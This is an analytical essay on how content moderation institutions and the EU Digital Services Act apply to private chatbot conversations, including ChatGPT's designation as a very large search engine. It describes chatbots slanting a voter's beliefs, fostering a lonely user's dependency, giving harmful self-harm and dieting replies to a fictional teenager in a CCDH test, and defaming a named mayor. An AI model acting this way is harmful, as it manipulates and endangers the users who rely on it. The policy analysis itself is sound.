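# Which platform content moderation institutions fit conversational AI and which fail

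## Platform moderation and private chatbot conversations

Content moderation is the rules and procedures an online service uses to decide what material to keep, restrict or remove, and who may use the service. It developed on social networks, video sites and forums, where users post material for other users. Companies and lawmakers have since built institutions around it: channels for reporting illegal posts, published statistics, appeal bodies and, in the European Union, yearly risk assessments checked by outside auditors. The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU regulation, now requires much of this from online intermediaries and places the heaviest duties on the largest ones.

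With a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, by contrast, one person types a message, the provider's language model writes the reply, and normally no other user reads either. How much platform institutions can do in these conversations is now a practical question. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026, and the added duties start in January 2027 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*).

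### How a platform moderates a post

Suppose a user posts a photograph of a neighbour with a caption insulting the neighbour's religion. Friends and strangers see it. One of them reports it, or a classifier (a program that labels whether a message, conversation or user has a given feature) flags it. The company checks the post against its own rules and the law, and takes it down. It sends the user a notice giving the reason, and the user may appeal.

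*Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel et al., 2021) divides content moderation into six phases: definition, detection, evaluation, enforcement, appeal and education. Definition means writing the rules and telling users about them. Detection can happen before publication, as when a service screens uploads for child sexual abuse material, or afterwards. It can draw on the post itself or on metadata such as how often an account posts. In evaluation, a person, a program or both decide whether the post breaks a rule. To enforce a rule, a company can remove the post, attach a warning, switch off comments, show the post to fewer people, cut off the income it earns or suspend the account. Education covers everything that teaches users the rules, including notices explaining why a post was removed. On Reddit and Wikipedia, volunteers do much of this work.

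*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that classifiers are the first line of moderation on almost all major social networks, while people mostly review edge cases, hear appeals and label training data. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them. The error rate across all decisions is probably lower, since people presumably appeal when they think they have a case. In the first half of 2025, platforms took 99% of their moderation decisions to enforce their own terms and conditions rather than the law.

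Every step in this process handles an item: one post, which a user wrote, which other people can see, and which has an address.

### The institutions

Notice-and-takedown is the oldest arrangement considered here, and the DSA's version is called notice-and-action. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a hosting service (one that stores information at a user's request) of a specific item they think is illegal, giving their reasons and the item's exact electronic location, such as a web address. The service must then decide what to do and tell the notifier its decision. A sufficiently clear notice counts as knowledge, and a host that knows of illegal content loses its protection from liability if it doesn't act quickly.

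Transparency reports contain statistics on content moderation. The DSA requires most intermediaries to publish them at least once a year, with figures on official orders, notices, restrictions, complaints and reversals, and indicators of how often automated tools make mistakes.

An oversight board reviews a company's moderation decisions from outside the company's chain of command. The best-known example, the Oversight Board, hears cases about Facebook, Instagram and Threads. According to its *How we do our work*, users can appeal to the board after exhausting Meta's own appeals process. The board chooses which cases to hear, and Meta must carry out its decisions unless doing so could break the law. The board also makes recommendations about Meta's rules in general.

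Risk assessment with audit applies once the Commission designates a service with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Each year the provider must assess the service's "systemic risks", which include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and take reasonable measures against them. An outside firm then audits whether the provider has met its duties. Notices, statistics and board cases all start from individual items, whereas a risk assessment starts from the design of the service, which is important for chatbots.

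### Five differences

On a public platform, a stranger who sees a cruel post can report it, and a journalist can write about it. A private chatbot conversation has no such bystanders, because only the user and the provider can see it. OpenAI, for example, lets a limited number of authorised staff access users' ChatGPT content and may send selected portions to contractors for annotation and safety work. Encrypted messaging is in one way harder to moderate, because the host cannot read the messages. Kamara and colleagues concluded that user reports and metadata analysis were the detection methods most likely to preserve users' privacy there. User reports work on a messaging service because the person who receives an abusive message has good reason to complain about the sender. In a chatbot conversation, the only person who can complain is the one the chatbot is advising or comforting, and that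 person may be happy with the responses. The provider can read the whole conversation, but it would be judging its own product.

The disputed text in a chatbot conversation is also the provider's own. A social network judges other people's words, and its legal position depends on that. The DSA defines content moderation as activity aimed at information "provided by recipients of the service", and under recital 18 the liability exemptions do not cover information that comes from the provider itself. Chatbot companies do moderate in the ordinary sense when they block a user's request or close an account. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term more broadly, to include how chatbots handle election topics across languages and interfaces. But a company that decides how its model should answer is designing a product, and when it reviews those answers it is reviewing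 its own work. One advantage is that it can change how its model writes, whereas Facebook has no such control over how its users write.

Another difference is that a chatbot generates each answer afresh. When a platform takes down a post, the post disappears for everyone, and software can compare later uploads with it to catch copies. Deleting a chatbot's reply removes it from one user's history but does not change the model, so the next person to ask may get the same bad advice in different words. A lasting fix requires changing the model, its instructions or the filters around it. Because answers vary, a single bad reply also does not show whether it was a rare accident or the model's usual answer, which makes individual complaints hard to interpret.

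A chatbot's answers also depend on the user and on what came earlier in the conversation. Social media feeds personalise the selection and order of posts, but each post reads the same to everyone. A reviewer who copies a reported question into a new chat may get a harmless reply and dismiss the report. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test of undesirable chatbot behaviour, includes 229 conversations in which the first violation comes after the opening exchange. For similar reasons, *DelusionEval* (2026) tests models on conversation histories from people who reported "delusional spirals", in which long exchanges with a chatbot fed false beliefs.

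Finally, harm may build over weeks although no single message breaks a rule. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) cites two reported suicide cases in which the users had talked intensively with companion chatbots for weeks or months beforehand. Those accounts do not establish that the chatbots caused the deaths, but they do give a reason to look at whole conversations. Platforms have some experience of judging patterns. They have relied mainly on metadata to find networks of fake accounts working together, because the accounts' behaviour reveals them. Chatbot moderation differs because the pattern may lie inside one person's ordinary use of the product.

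### Persuasion harm and dependency harm

Two kinds of harm bring all five differences together.

Persuasion harm occurs when a chatbot changes a person's beliefs or choices in a way the person would object to or that serves someone else's ends. In a hypothetical case, Marta's city is holding a referendum on a new tram line, and over six weeks she asks a chatbot about routes, costs and building noise. Every reply is accurate and courteous. But the model explains the case against the tram a little more fully than the case for it, and returns to the cost whenever she mentions her rent, though nobody at the company intended this. She votes no, believing she has weighed both sides, but she would object if she saw how the replies were slanted.

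Dependency harm is emotional or practical reliance on a chatbot that damages the user's health, relationships or ability to act alone. For example, a man named Jonas might move to a city where he knows nobody and start talking to a chatbot in the evenings. Its replies are kind, and it remembers his day and asks how his meeting went. It never tells him to avoid other people. By the fourth month, he is talking to it for three hours a night, sleeping badly and not answering his sister's calls.

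A moderator could read every line of both histories and find nothing to remove.

Persuasion and reliance are not wrong in themselves, and the definitions do not treat them as wrong. If Marta had asked for the strongest case against the tram and found it convincing, she would have got what she wanted. Someone with dyslexia who has a chatbot check every letter relies on it heavily and may be much better off. But both definitions contain a causal claim, which is hard to verify. Jonas may have been withdrawing from his family anyway, and may have turned to the chatbot because he was already lonely. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) has the same problem with real users. It links certain chatbot tactics to conversations about twice as long, but this is a correlation among people who had already reported harm. Jonas's transcripts cannot show what the chatbot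 did to him, because they do not show how he would have fared without it or with a version that behaved differently.

### Four questions for any institution

Whether an institution could deal with cases like these depends on who can see the problem, what unit the institution judges, what standard it applies, and what remedy follows. The unit could be a message, a conversation, a user's whole history, or the model's behaviour across many users.

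These questions are easy to answer for the insulting caption. Anyone who can open the post can see the problem. The post is the unit of moderation, the standard is the company's rule on hateful speech or national law, and the remedy is removal.

Platform moderation fits Jonas's case much less well. The provider holds the record of his conversations, while his sister notices the missed calls but not the conversations behind them. Moderation would have to assess several months of one person's use, and the right standard is unclear because three hours a night might harm him but be harmless, or even helpful, for someone housebound. Deleting messages would achieve nothing. A remedy would have to change how the chatbot responds to this kind of use, for instance by prompting breaks or encouraging contact with other people.

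Marta's case needs yet another unit of review, the model itself. Her own transcript might look balanced enough, and the tilt might only show when someone compares the replies that hundreds of voters received. Judging the model requires a standard of fair treatment, on which supporters and opponents of the tram may well disagree. The provider can correct the model for the next referendum, but Marta cannot change the vote she has already cast.

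A moderation body's evidence, standards and powers constrain one another. A body that sees only single messages cannot enforce a standard about months of use. It can also do little about a fault it finds in the model if its only power is to delete messages.

### Where chatbot output becomes public

Some chatbot output does leave the private conversation, and there the older institutions work better.

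Shared links are the simplest case because they give a conversation readers who can report it and a fixed location they can cite in a notice. A ChatGPT user can create a link that lets other people read a conversation. For personal accounts, OpenAI treats the shared chat as a snapshot, so messages the user adds later do not appear automatically. Shared chats can also reach more people than the user intended. In 2025 the magazine Fast Company found more than 4,500 shared ChatGPT links in Google's index, some of them containing names, résumés and confidential work material, according to Search Engine Journal. OpenAI withdrew the option that let users make chats discoverable through search engines. Shared links are weak evidence about chatbots in general, because users choose which conversations to share and the record stops at the moment of sharing.

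Custom bots are another exception. ChatGPT users can build "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot adapted to a particular purpose, and share them with others. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) treat these as the part of ChatGPT that most resembles an online platform. A published bot has a maker and a public listing, so OpenAI can take it down much as a social media platform removes a post. Users can report GPTs, shared links and conversations, according to OpenAI's *Privacy and policies* help pages. But chats with a custom bot are as private as any others, and removing a bad bot depends on someone noticing what it does.

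People also use chatbots to generate images and text that they post to social networks. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 40 popular social platforms. About two-thirds explicitly described how they govern AI-generated content, most often by applying their existing rules to it or by requiring disclosure, and the rest relied on their general policies. This approach is reasonable for such material because a faked intimate picture of a classmate does the same damage whatever software made it, and the network can remove it without knowing anything about the model.

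Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, combines features of private chat and social media when it replies to users in public threads. The company's model writes the reply, as in a private chat, but anyone reading the thread can flag it and argue with it.

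## Which parts of a chatbot EU platform law covers

The DSA sorts online services into categories and attaches different duties to each, so a chatbot's classification determines which of these institutions its provider must accept in the EU. Lawmakers wrote the categories mostly for companies that carry, store or find other people's information, and chatbot providers only partly fit that description.

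### How the DSA sorts services

The regulation applies only to "intermediary services", of which Article 3 lists three kinds. A "mere conduit", such as an internet access provider, transmits users' information. A caching service keeps temporary copies to speed up transmission. A hosting service stores users' information at their request. An online platform is a hosting service that also disseminates this information to the public, meaning to a potentially unlimited number of people. Facebook is therefore an online platform, while a private cloud drive is only a hosting service.

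The duties come in layers. Every intermediary must offer contact points, publish clear terms and, unless it is a small firm, report on its moderation. Hosting services must also handle notices of illegal content and give reasons for their restrictions. Online platforms have further duties on complaints, interface design and the protection of minors. The top layer, which includes risk assessments and audits, applies to platforms and search engines the Commission has designated as very large.

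Search engines fit badly into this scheme. Article 3 defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format", but does not specify whether it is a conduit, a cache or a host. A very large platform has the duties of all four layers, while a very large search engine clearly has those of the bottom and top layers but may not have those of the middle two, which contain most of the classic moderation institutions.

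### The designation of ChatGPT

The Commission's published reasoning is brief. In a statement quoted in Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, it describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine". The only services previously designated as very large online search engines were Google Search, with 364 million declared monthly users, and Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, groups ChatGPT with WhatsApp and the gaming service Roblox as recent cases in which the Commission applied fixed definitions to services that had changed considerably.

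OpenAI supplied the user numbers itself, since search engines must publish their average monthly EU users at least every six months. Lorente and Gardhouse give 120.4 million users of ChatGPT search for the six months to September 2025. Search Engine Journal reported 159.1 million for the six months to March 2026, the figure that led to the designation. OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page, now gives 185.6 million for the six months to September 2026, more than four times the threshold. These figures leave out people who use ChatGPT without its search features, as an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to the news site Euractiv, according to PYMNTS.

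The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", before the added duties start, which matches the period in Article 33. OpenAI must complete its first risk assessment by the same date. Press reports give different dates for the start of the duties. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) gives the end of December, and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU's DSA* (2026) gives the end of November.

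An OpenAI spokesperson told the press that the company was preparing to comply. Designated companies can also challenge their designation in court, as Amazon and the fashion retailer Zalando did, and a court would probably have to consider the arguments below.

### Whether a service that writes its answers is an intermediary

Marco Bassini of Tilburg University raises the most basic doubt in Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*. The DSA assumes that an intermediary stays essentially neutral towards the content and so has no editorial responsibility for it, which is hard to say of a company whose own model writes the answers. Bassini sees a possible reply in the DSA's words "in any format", because a summary of web pages could count as a search result just as a list of links does. But it is hard to say where compiling other people's material ends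 and editorial work begins, and the answer may well differ from one message to the next. For example, a reply that condenses five news articles and links to them is much closer to a page of search results than advice on whether to leave a husband is.

Hacker and colleagues (2023), whom Lorente and Gardhouse quote, make a related objection to treating generative models as hosting services. Users request information through their prompts, but the model produces the text, so users can hardly be the ones providing it. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2011 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can lose its status as a host by abandoning neutrality, for example by promoting its users' content. Writing the content is a larger departure from neutrality than promoting it.

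Lorente and Gardhouse accept this objection for the model's replies, but base their own case on the prompts and custom GPTs that users supply. OpenAI stores the prompts users write. Users can reopen, share and continue old conversations, so storage is part of the service they request, even if they never think about it. Lorente and Gardhouse also note that the phrase "direct request" appears in recital 14's explanation of dissemination to the public, while the definition of hosting has no such wording. Custom GPTs are a clearer case, because their makers upload instructions and files and expect OpenAI to keep them until someone deletes them.

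Both sides can be right because they are talking about different text. In the earlier example, Jonas's messages to the chatbot would be hosted information, and the chatbot's replies would be the provider's own information.

If prompts counted as hosted content, OpenAI would owe users a statement of reasons when it closed an account because of what they had typed. Article 18 would also require it to inform the authorities promptly if it became aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. A right to report illegal prompts would achieve less, because outsiders don't see them. None of these duties applies to the chatbot's replies, which cause persuasion and dependency harms.

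Lorente and Gardhouse go further, arguing that search engines in general are hosting services because they store queries to improve and personalise results, though they acknowledge that scholars have not reached a consensus. One of their arguments is that EU lawmakers rejected a proposal to list search engines as a separate kind of intermediary, which suggests that search engines belong in an existing category. This seems weak evidence for hosting in particular, since the proposal would have given search engines the liability protection of caching services.

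OpenAI offers a form for reporting illegal content "pursuant to Article 16". This fits the view that at least some of ChatGPT counts as hosting, though a cautious company might offer such a form even if none of it did.

### Search features or the whole chatbot

Even if ChatGPT is an intermediary, it is unclear how much of the product the designation covers. The Commission designated "ChatGPT", but the user count that justified this covers only search. Before the decision, an expert named Barata objected in Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search, and wanted to distinguish tools that assist a search from "the delivery of elaborated answers". MLex reported that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers asked the Commission whether search and conversation are one service or two, and whether treating them as two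 would leave gaps.

Users would have trouble telling which legal category they are in, and could move between the two several times in an evening without noticing, because the software itself determines when to run a web search. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a 2025 estimate that it does so for 46% of queries.

Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even without web access, so all its users should count towards the threshold. Developers train these models on much of the internet, they argue, and a model that answers from its training serves the same purpose as a search engine that looks pages up in an index. This stretches the definition a long way, because Article 3 refers to searches of websites and a model answering from its training visits none. They also cite a recital in the AI Act, the EU's separate law on artificial intelligence, but the recital describes a chatbot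 that searches the web and then works the results into its answer. Under their argument, almost every chatbot built on a general language model would also count as a search engine, including apps that people use only for company.

Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for a more modest route, treating plain chat as a related system under Article 34, but they do not regard the matter as settled. Article 34 requires a designated provider to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". The decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions, and they compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not for its messaging.

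OpenAI could use the Snapchat comparison to argue that plain chat falls outside the law, as messaging did. But Snapchat's users write their own private messages, and the company can redesign its public feed without changing those messages. OpenAI's models write both search answers and ordinary conversation, so training that makes a model warmer or more agreeable is likely to affect both. It would be difficult to assess the design of the search answers while ignoring the model that writes them. A narrow reading could still limit the assessment to how the model behaves when it searches.

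The choice makes little difference for Marta, the voter in the earlier example who asked about a tram referendum. A chatbot would probably search the web to answer questions about local routes and costs, and the listed systemic risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. But Jonas mostly talks about his day, so OpenAI might have no duty under the DSA to assess the risk to people like him unless plain chat falls under Article 34.

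The broader reading seems more likely to prevail. The Commission called the whole product a hybrid and listed users' mental well-being among the risks that the newly designated services must assess. Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require well-being safeguards inside the application, possibly including emergency mechanisms for users in immediate danger. Such safeguards would be of limited use if they worked only during web searches.

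### What applies, article by article

The table is based on the final text of the *Digital Services Act* and on ChatGPT's current designation as a very large online search engine.

| Article | Duty | Services the text names | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–15 | Contact points, clear terms, moderation reports | All intermediaries | Yes |
| 16 | Let anyone report illegal content and decide on the report | Hosting services | Only for parts that count as hosting |
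| 17 | Give users reasons for removals and suspensions | Hosting services | Only for parts that count as hosting |
| 18 | Report suspected crimes that threaten life or safety | Hosting services | Only for parts that count as hosting |
| 20–21 | Handle complaints; take part in out-of-court dispute settlement | Online platforms | Only for parts that count as a platform |
| 22–23 | Give priority to trusted flaggers (approved expert notifiers); suspend repeat abusers | Online platforms | Only for parts that count as a platform |
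| 25 | Do not deceive or manipulate users through the interface | Online platforms | Only for parts that count as a platform |
| 26 | Label advertisements; do not target them using sensitive personal data | Online platforms | Only for parts that count as a platform |
| 28 | Protect minors | Online platforms | Only for parts that count as a platform |
| 34–35 | Assess systemic risks and reduce them | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes; coverage of plain chat disputed |
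| 37 | Pay for a yearly independent audit | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
| 38 | Offer a recommender option without profiling | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, if it has a recommender system |
| 39 | Publish a repository of advertisements | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, if it shows advertisements |
| 40 | Give regulators and vetted researchers access to data | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
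| 42 | Report every six months; publish risk assessments and audits | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes, except staffing details required only of platforms |

Article 25 comes closest to a rule against persuasion harm. It prohibits online platforms from designing or operating an interface in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users or otherwise seriously impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. It does not cover a search engine that is not also a platform.

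Even for a platform, Article 25 might do little about what a chatbot writes. The practices it names for possible guidance concern buttons and menus: giving one option more prominence, repeating a request the user has already answered, and making it harder to cancel a service than to sign up. The DSA defines an online interface broadly, as "any software", so a regulator could try to apply the article to slanted replies, but this would be a new use of it. The article also excludes practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection, which include many of the ways a company might manipulate its customers.

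Article 28 requires platforms that minors can access to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. For ChatGPT as a search engine, the provider must instead address the protection of minors through risk assessment. Article 34 lists negative effects on the protection of minors among the systemic risks, and Article 35 mentions age verification and parental controls as possible measures. The provider therefore makes the first judgement of what is needed.

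Articles 38 and 39 contain a drafting problem. Both name search engines, but Article 3 defines "recommender system" and "advertisement" as things that an online platform uses or presents. Under a literal reading, a search engine that is not a platform could have neither. Lawmakers can hardly have meant this, because the references to search engines would then have little purpose. The Council of the European Union's earlier text of Article 38 also named only platforms, and the final version added search engines.

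Vermeulen and Lemoine expect OpenAI to need a public repository of ads, because it announced shortly before the designation that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe. As the law is written, however, the duty to label each ad for the person seeing it applies only to platforms.

Recommender systems are harder to identify in a chatbot. Choosing which sources to cite probably counts, because the definition includes ranking information in response to a search. It is less clear whether adapting replies to what a user said last week counts. Bassini notes that the consequences for OpenAI's business model could be significant if the duty covered this kind of personalisation. Covering it might also help with dependency, since a lonely user may find it harder to stop using a chatbot that remembers their day.

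Custom GPTs could bring some platform duties back. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that public ones meet the definition of an online platform because any registered user can find and open them. Ordinary platform duties have no 45-million threshold, so they would apply to this part of ChatGPT without a further designation. OpenAI could invoke the exception in Article 3 for a minor feature that, for objective and technical reasons, cannot be used without the main service. Custom GPTs run inside ChatGPT, so the remaining question is whether they are minor, and Lorente and Gardhouse note that precise user numbers are unknown. Platform status would still fit the maker's instructions and files much better than the replies the model generates from them.

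### Chatbots outside the top tier

An assistant that searches the web but has fewer than 45 million EU users is in much the same legal category as ChatGPT. Its provider must publish user numbers and meet the general rules for intermediaries, but does not have to assess systemic risks, undergo audits or give vetted researchers access. If an assistant had 60 million EU users and only 40 million of them used its search features, a count like OpenAI's, which includes only search users, would keep it below the 45 million threshold. The Commission may, however, rely on information other than the provider's own figures. TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that classification would be "case-by-case", so a language model that passed the threshold would not automatically be designated.

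Vetted researchers can demand data on an AI feature inside a service that the Commission has already designated. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using this access to study whether Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, draw readers away from news sites. Researchers could not demand the same data from the provider of a small, independent assistant that produced similar summaries.

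The DSA covers less of companion apps, which offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner. An app that does not search the web is not a search engine under the ordinary reading of Article 3. If it offers only private chats with characters the company made, it is probably not a platform either, and is at most a hosting service for what its users type. Article 33 allows the Commission to designate only platforms and search engines, so such an app could have 100 million users in the EU and still be ineligible. It would not have to publish its user numbers either, because that duty also covers only platforms and search engines. If the model's authorship of the replies meant that the app was not an intermediary, the DSA would not apply to it at all.

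If users can publish characters for strangers to talk to, however, those characters resemble public custom GPTs, so the app would be an online platform on Lorente and Gardhouse's reasoning. Articles 25 and 28 would then apply regardless of how many users the app had, unless the company qualified as a micro or small enterprise. A companion app with a public gallery could therefore be under a ban on manipulative interfaces that binds neither ChatGPT as a search engine nor an app with a single in-house companion. This is odd, because whether an app has a gallery is a poor indicator of how dependent its users become.

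The DSA leaves in place other EU law that applies to these apps, including consumer protection, product safety and data protection rules. But Bassini describes ChatGPT's designation as a response to the lack of any regulation requiring providers to assess and reduce systemic risks at the application level. Although much of what companion apps sell is emotional attachment, those with neither web search nor public characters still face no such requirement.

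## Notices, takedown and appeals

OpenAI takes reports of illegal content in ChatGPT through a web form, although whether Article 16 of the DSA applies to search engines is unsettled. The possible effect of a report depends on the procedure behind it, which developed from a rule about liability for other people's material.

### The liability bargain

A company that hosts millions of files cannot know what is in all of them. If it were liable for every illegal file, it would have to screen everything or stop taking uploads, but if it were never liable, it would have little reason to help the people those files harm. Notice-and-takedown is a compromise in which the company is not liable for a user's material until it knows about it, and must then act quickly or risk liability. A notice gives the company that knowledge, and with it a legal reason to act on a stranger's complaint.

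The US Congress passed the best-known early notice-and-takedown law in 1998, for copyright only. Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* explains that the law shields hosts that unknowingly store infringing material, provided they remove it "expeditiously" once the copyright owner notifies them. A host must also act without a notice if it becomes aware of facts that make the infringement apparent, which lawyers call "red flag" knowledge. The text of section 512 on GovInfo allows the user who posted the material to object in a counter-notice. The host then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner has gone to court.

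This arrangement gives hosts a reason to remove too much, because losing a lawful video harms a host less than the lawsuit it might lose by keeping an infringing one.

Article 6 of the *Digital Services Act* applies the same bargain to illegal content of every kind, and Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor what users store. The Act's procedure is much more detailed than the American one, and a good part of it protects users whose posts the company has removed.

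### From notice to outside settlement

Suppose the neighbour in the earlier example thinks the post insulting their religion is illegal hate speech and sends the platform a notice. The notice should contain the reasons, the post's web address, the neighbour's name and email address, and a statement of good faith. The platform must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and objective way, and say if it used automated tools. The notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent provider could see that the post is illegal "without a detailed legal examination", so the platform keeps its protection if the notice is vague or legally difficult.

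If the platform removes the post, Article 17 entitles the person who posted it to a statement of reasons. The statement must include what the platform restricted, the facts and rule it relied on, and how to challenge the decision. The same duty applies when a platform hides a post, stops it earning money or suspends the account.

The poster can then complain to the platform under Article 20 about the removal, and the neighbour can complain about a decision to leave the post up. They have at least six months to do so, and the platform may not leave the outcome to software alone. If the complaint fails, Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body's decision does not bind the platform, but the process is cheap for users because the platform pays the body's fees if it loses and normally cannot recover its own costs if it wins.

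Article 22 also requires platforms to deal first with notices from trusted flaggers. These are organisations, such as child-protection hotlines, that a regulator has recognised as expert and independent of the platforms.

Even public posts are hard to report well. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that most users lack the legal knowledge to file a well-founded report. The researchers showed 450 people a simulated feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal under German law, and asked them to report illegal posts under the right legal provision. Some participants had help from an AI assistant, which was deliberately made wrong in part of the test. When the assistant was wrong, people chose more accurately if it had given arguments for and against several provisions than if it had recommended just one. Better forms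 could probably improve reports about posts in the same way, but they would do much less for a harm that no provision covers.

### A chatbot answer in the same procedure

Jonas, the man in the earlier example who talks to a chatbot for three hours a night, would probably never send a notice, because he thinks of those conversations as the best part of his day. His sister might well complain, but she has no text to quote and no web address to give. Marta, who asked a chatbot about a tram referendum, has no complaint because she believes she weighed both sides.

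Suppose Jonas does file a report after an argument with his sister. Article 16 covers "specific items of information" that the notifier considers illegal, but he has only several months of friendly, lawful messages from the chatbot. He might paste in the one where it said it had looked forward to their talk. A reviewer would correctly apply the rules and close the case.

The procedure also works poorly when a reply is plainly bad. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a common painkiller and a reviewer upholds the user's report, deleting the reply comes too late for that user, and deleting a chatbot's reply doesn't change the model.

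The later steps fit no better. Article 17 entitles whoever supplied the content to an explanation, but here the supplier is the provider. The complaint system assumes that the company is deciding between two users who disagree, but a complaint about a chatbot's answer is a dispute between a user and the company. An outside settlement body would be more impartial, but it would still be ruling on one answer that the user has already read. Trusted flaggers have the expertise to recognise a harmful pattern but no access to the conversations. They could run their own tests and send in the results, much as outside researchers can.

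The liability bargain is also weaker. Section 512(c) and Article 6 both protect the storage of material at a user's direction. A provider probably has no such protection for text that its own model wrote, so it has none to lose by ignoring a notice. This could leave the provider more exposed than a platform, since it might be liable for a bad answer before anyone complained. But that only helps the person complaining if the answer breaks some law, and a slightly slanted account of a tram line does not. Where a law does apply, a notice would still matter as evidence. A company that kept giving out a dangerous dose after several warnings would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

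### What would replace removal

A provider that wants to stop a bad answer from recurring can retrain the model. Retraining affects every conversation, but it takes time and may alter behaviour that nobody complained about. Rewriting the instructions the model receives at the start of each conversation is faster but cruder. The provider can also add a filter, a classifier that checks prompts or replies and blocks some of them. Filters work well for content that can be identified from a single message, such as a recipe for a poison, but poorly for problems that develop over many messages, such as a user's friendship with the model that has gone on too long.

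The provider could remind Jonas to take breaks, cap his hours or close his account. These limits would affect only him, so his own report might justify one, at least if it is mild. A needless reminder would do him very little harm, but closing the account of a lonely man with few other people to talk to could do real damage.

One notice is rarely enough to justify changing the model, its instructions or its filters, because those changes affect everyone. If someone reports that a chatbot encouraged a person to stop taking an antidepressant, the right response depends on how often this happens. If it happens in one of every ten conversations about antidepressants, the provider should act at once. If it happens in one of every ten million, a filter strict enough to prevent it might block many useful answers about side effects. The report would look the same in both cases, so it makes more sense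 to treat a notice as a reason to test the model than as a reason to change it. To test it, the provider would have to run the conversation again many times, with the same earlier messages and model version, and then search for similar cases.

One exception is a report showing that the model will produce sexual images of children. The provider can confirm the fault quickly and doesn't need to know how common it is before fixing it.

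OpenAI's published procedures remain close to the platform model. In its DSA transparency report for February to December 2024, OpenAI says it may respond to violations by closing an account, stopping a user from sharing a conversation, disabling a link the user has already shared, blocking a reported search result, restricting a custom GPT or removing a forum post. These measures all apply to account access or to material from users or other websites, and none changes how the model answers. On its current help page, OpenAI says reports may lead to "content removal, restriction, or other appropriate action". Appropriate action could include passing a report to the staff who train the model, but OpenAI does not commit to doing so.

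### A test of OpenAI's reporting form

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), an advocacy group that campaigns against harmful online content, tested OpenAI's form in September 2025. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* describes an account that researchers created for "Mimi", a fictional 13-year-old girl in Dublin. On 16 September they held two conversations with ChatGPT-5, one about self-harm and suicide and the other about eating disorders. They counted a response as harmful if it contained instructions, encouragement or information that could enable such behaviour, or made it seem positive or normal.

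The next day they reported the 20 most harmful responses separately through OpenAI's form for EU users. They chose "Violence and self-harm" as the reason and added the specific category. Then they watched Mimi's inbox for two weeks.

OpenAI replied once, on 24 September, without identifying which of the 20 reports it was answering. According to CCDH, the reply also did not address the harmful material ChatGPT had produced and offered Mimi no next step. CCDH's account contains no comment from OpenAI.

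The test used only one account and two conversations. CCDH, an advocacy group, designed it and judged the responses, and OpenAI has since released several newer models. Because the researchers picked out the worst responses, the results don't show how often ChatGPT answers a teenager this way. CCDH looked for harmful responses, whereas Article 16 covers illegal content, and some of the 20 responses may have been lawful.

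None of this explains the missing replies. If Article 16 applied, OpenAI had to send the account a confirmation and a decision for each report, even if it decided to do nothing. If the article did not apply, OpenAI's form still gave most of these reports no visible result. Somebody at the company may have read all 20 and acted on them. A person who reports a post can go back and see if it is gone, but Mimi would have no way to check whether the model had changed.

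The researchers recognised the responses as harmful, knew where to find the form and filled it in 20 times. A real 13-year-old looking for advice on extreme dieting would be much less likely to do any of this, so the form would probably miss most such cases even if OpenAI answered every report the same day.

### False statements about a named person

Notices work better when a chatbot says something false about an identifiable person. That person knows the truth, has a strong reason to complain and can usually cite a law.

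In 2023 Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, sent OpenAI a legal notice because ChatGPT had described him as guilty in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. By late 2024 ChatGPT would break off its reply when about to write his name. A filter like this is quick to install and works in every user's conversations, but it also blocks true statements about Hood and anything about other people who share his name.

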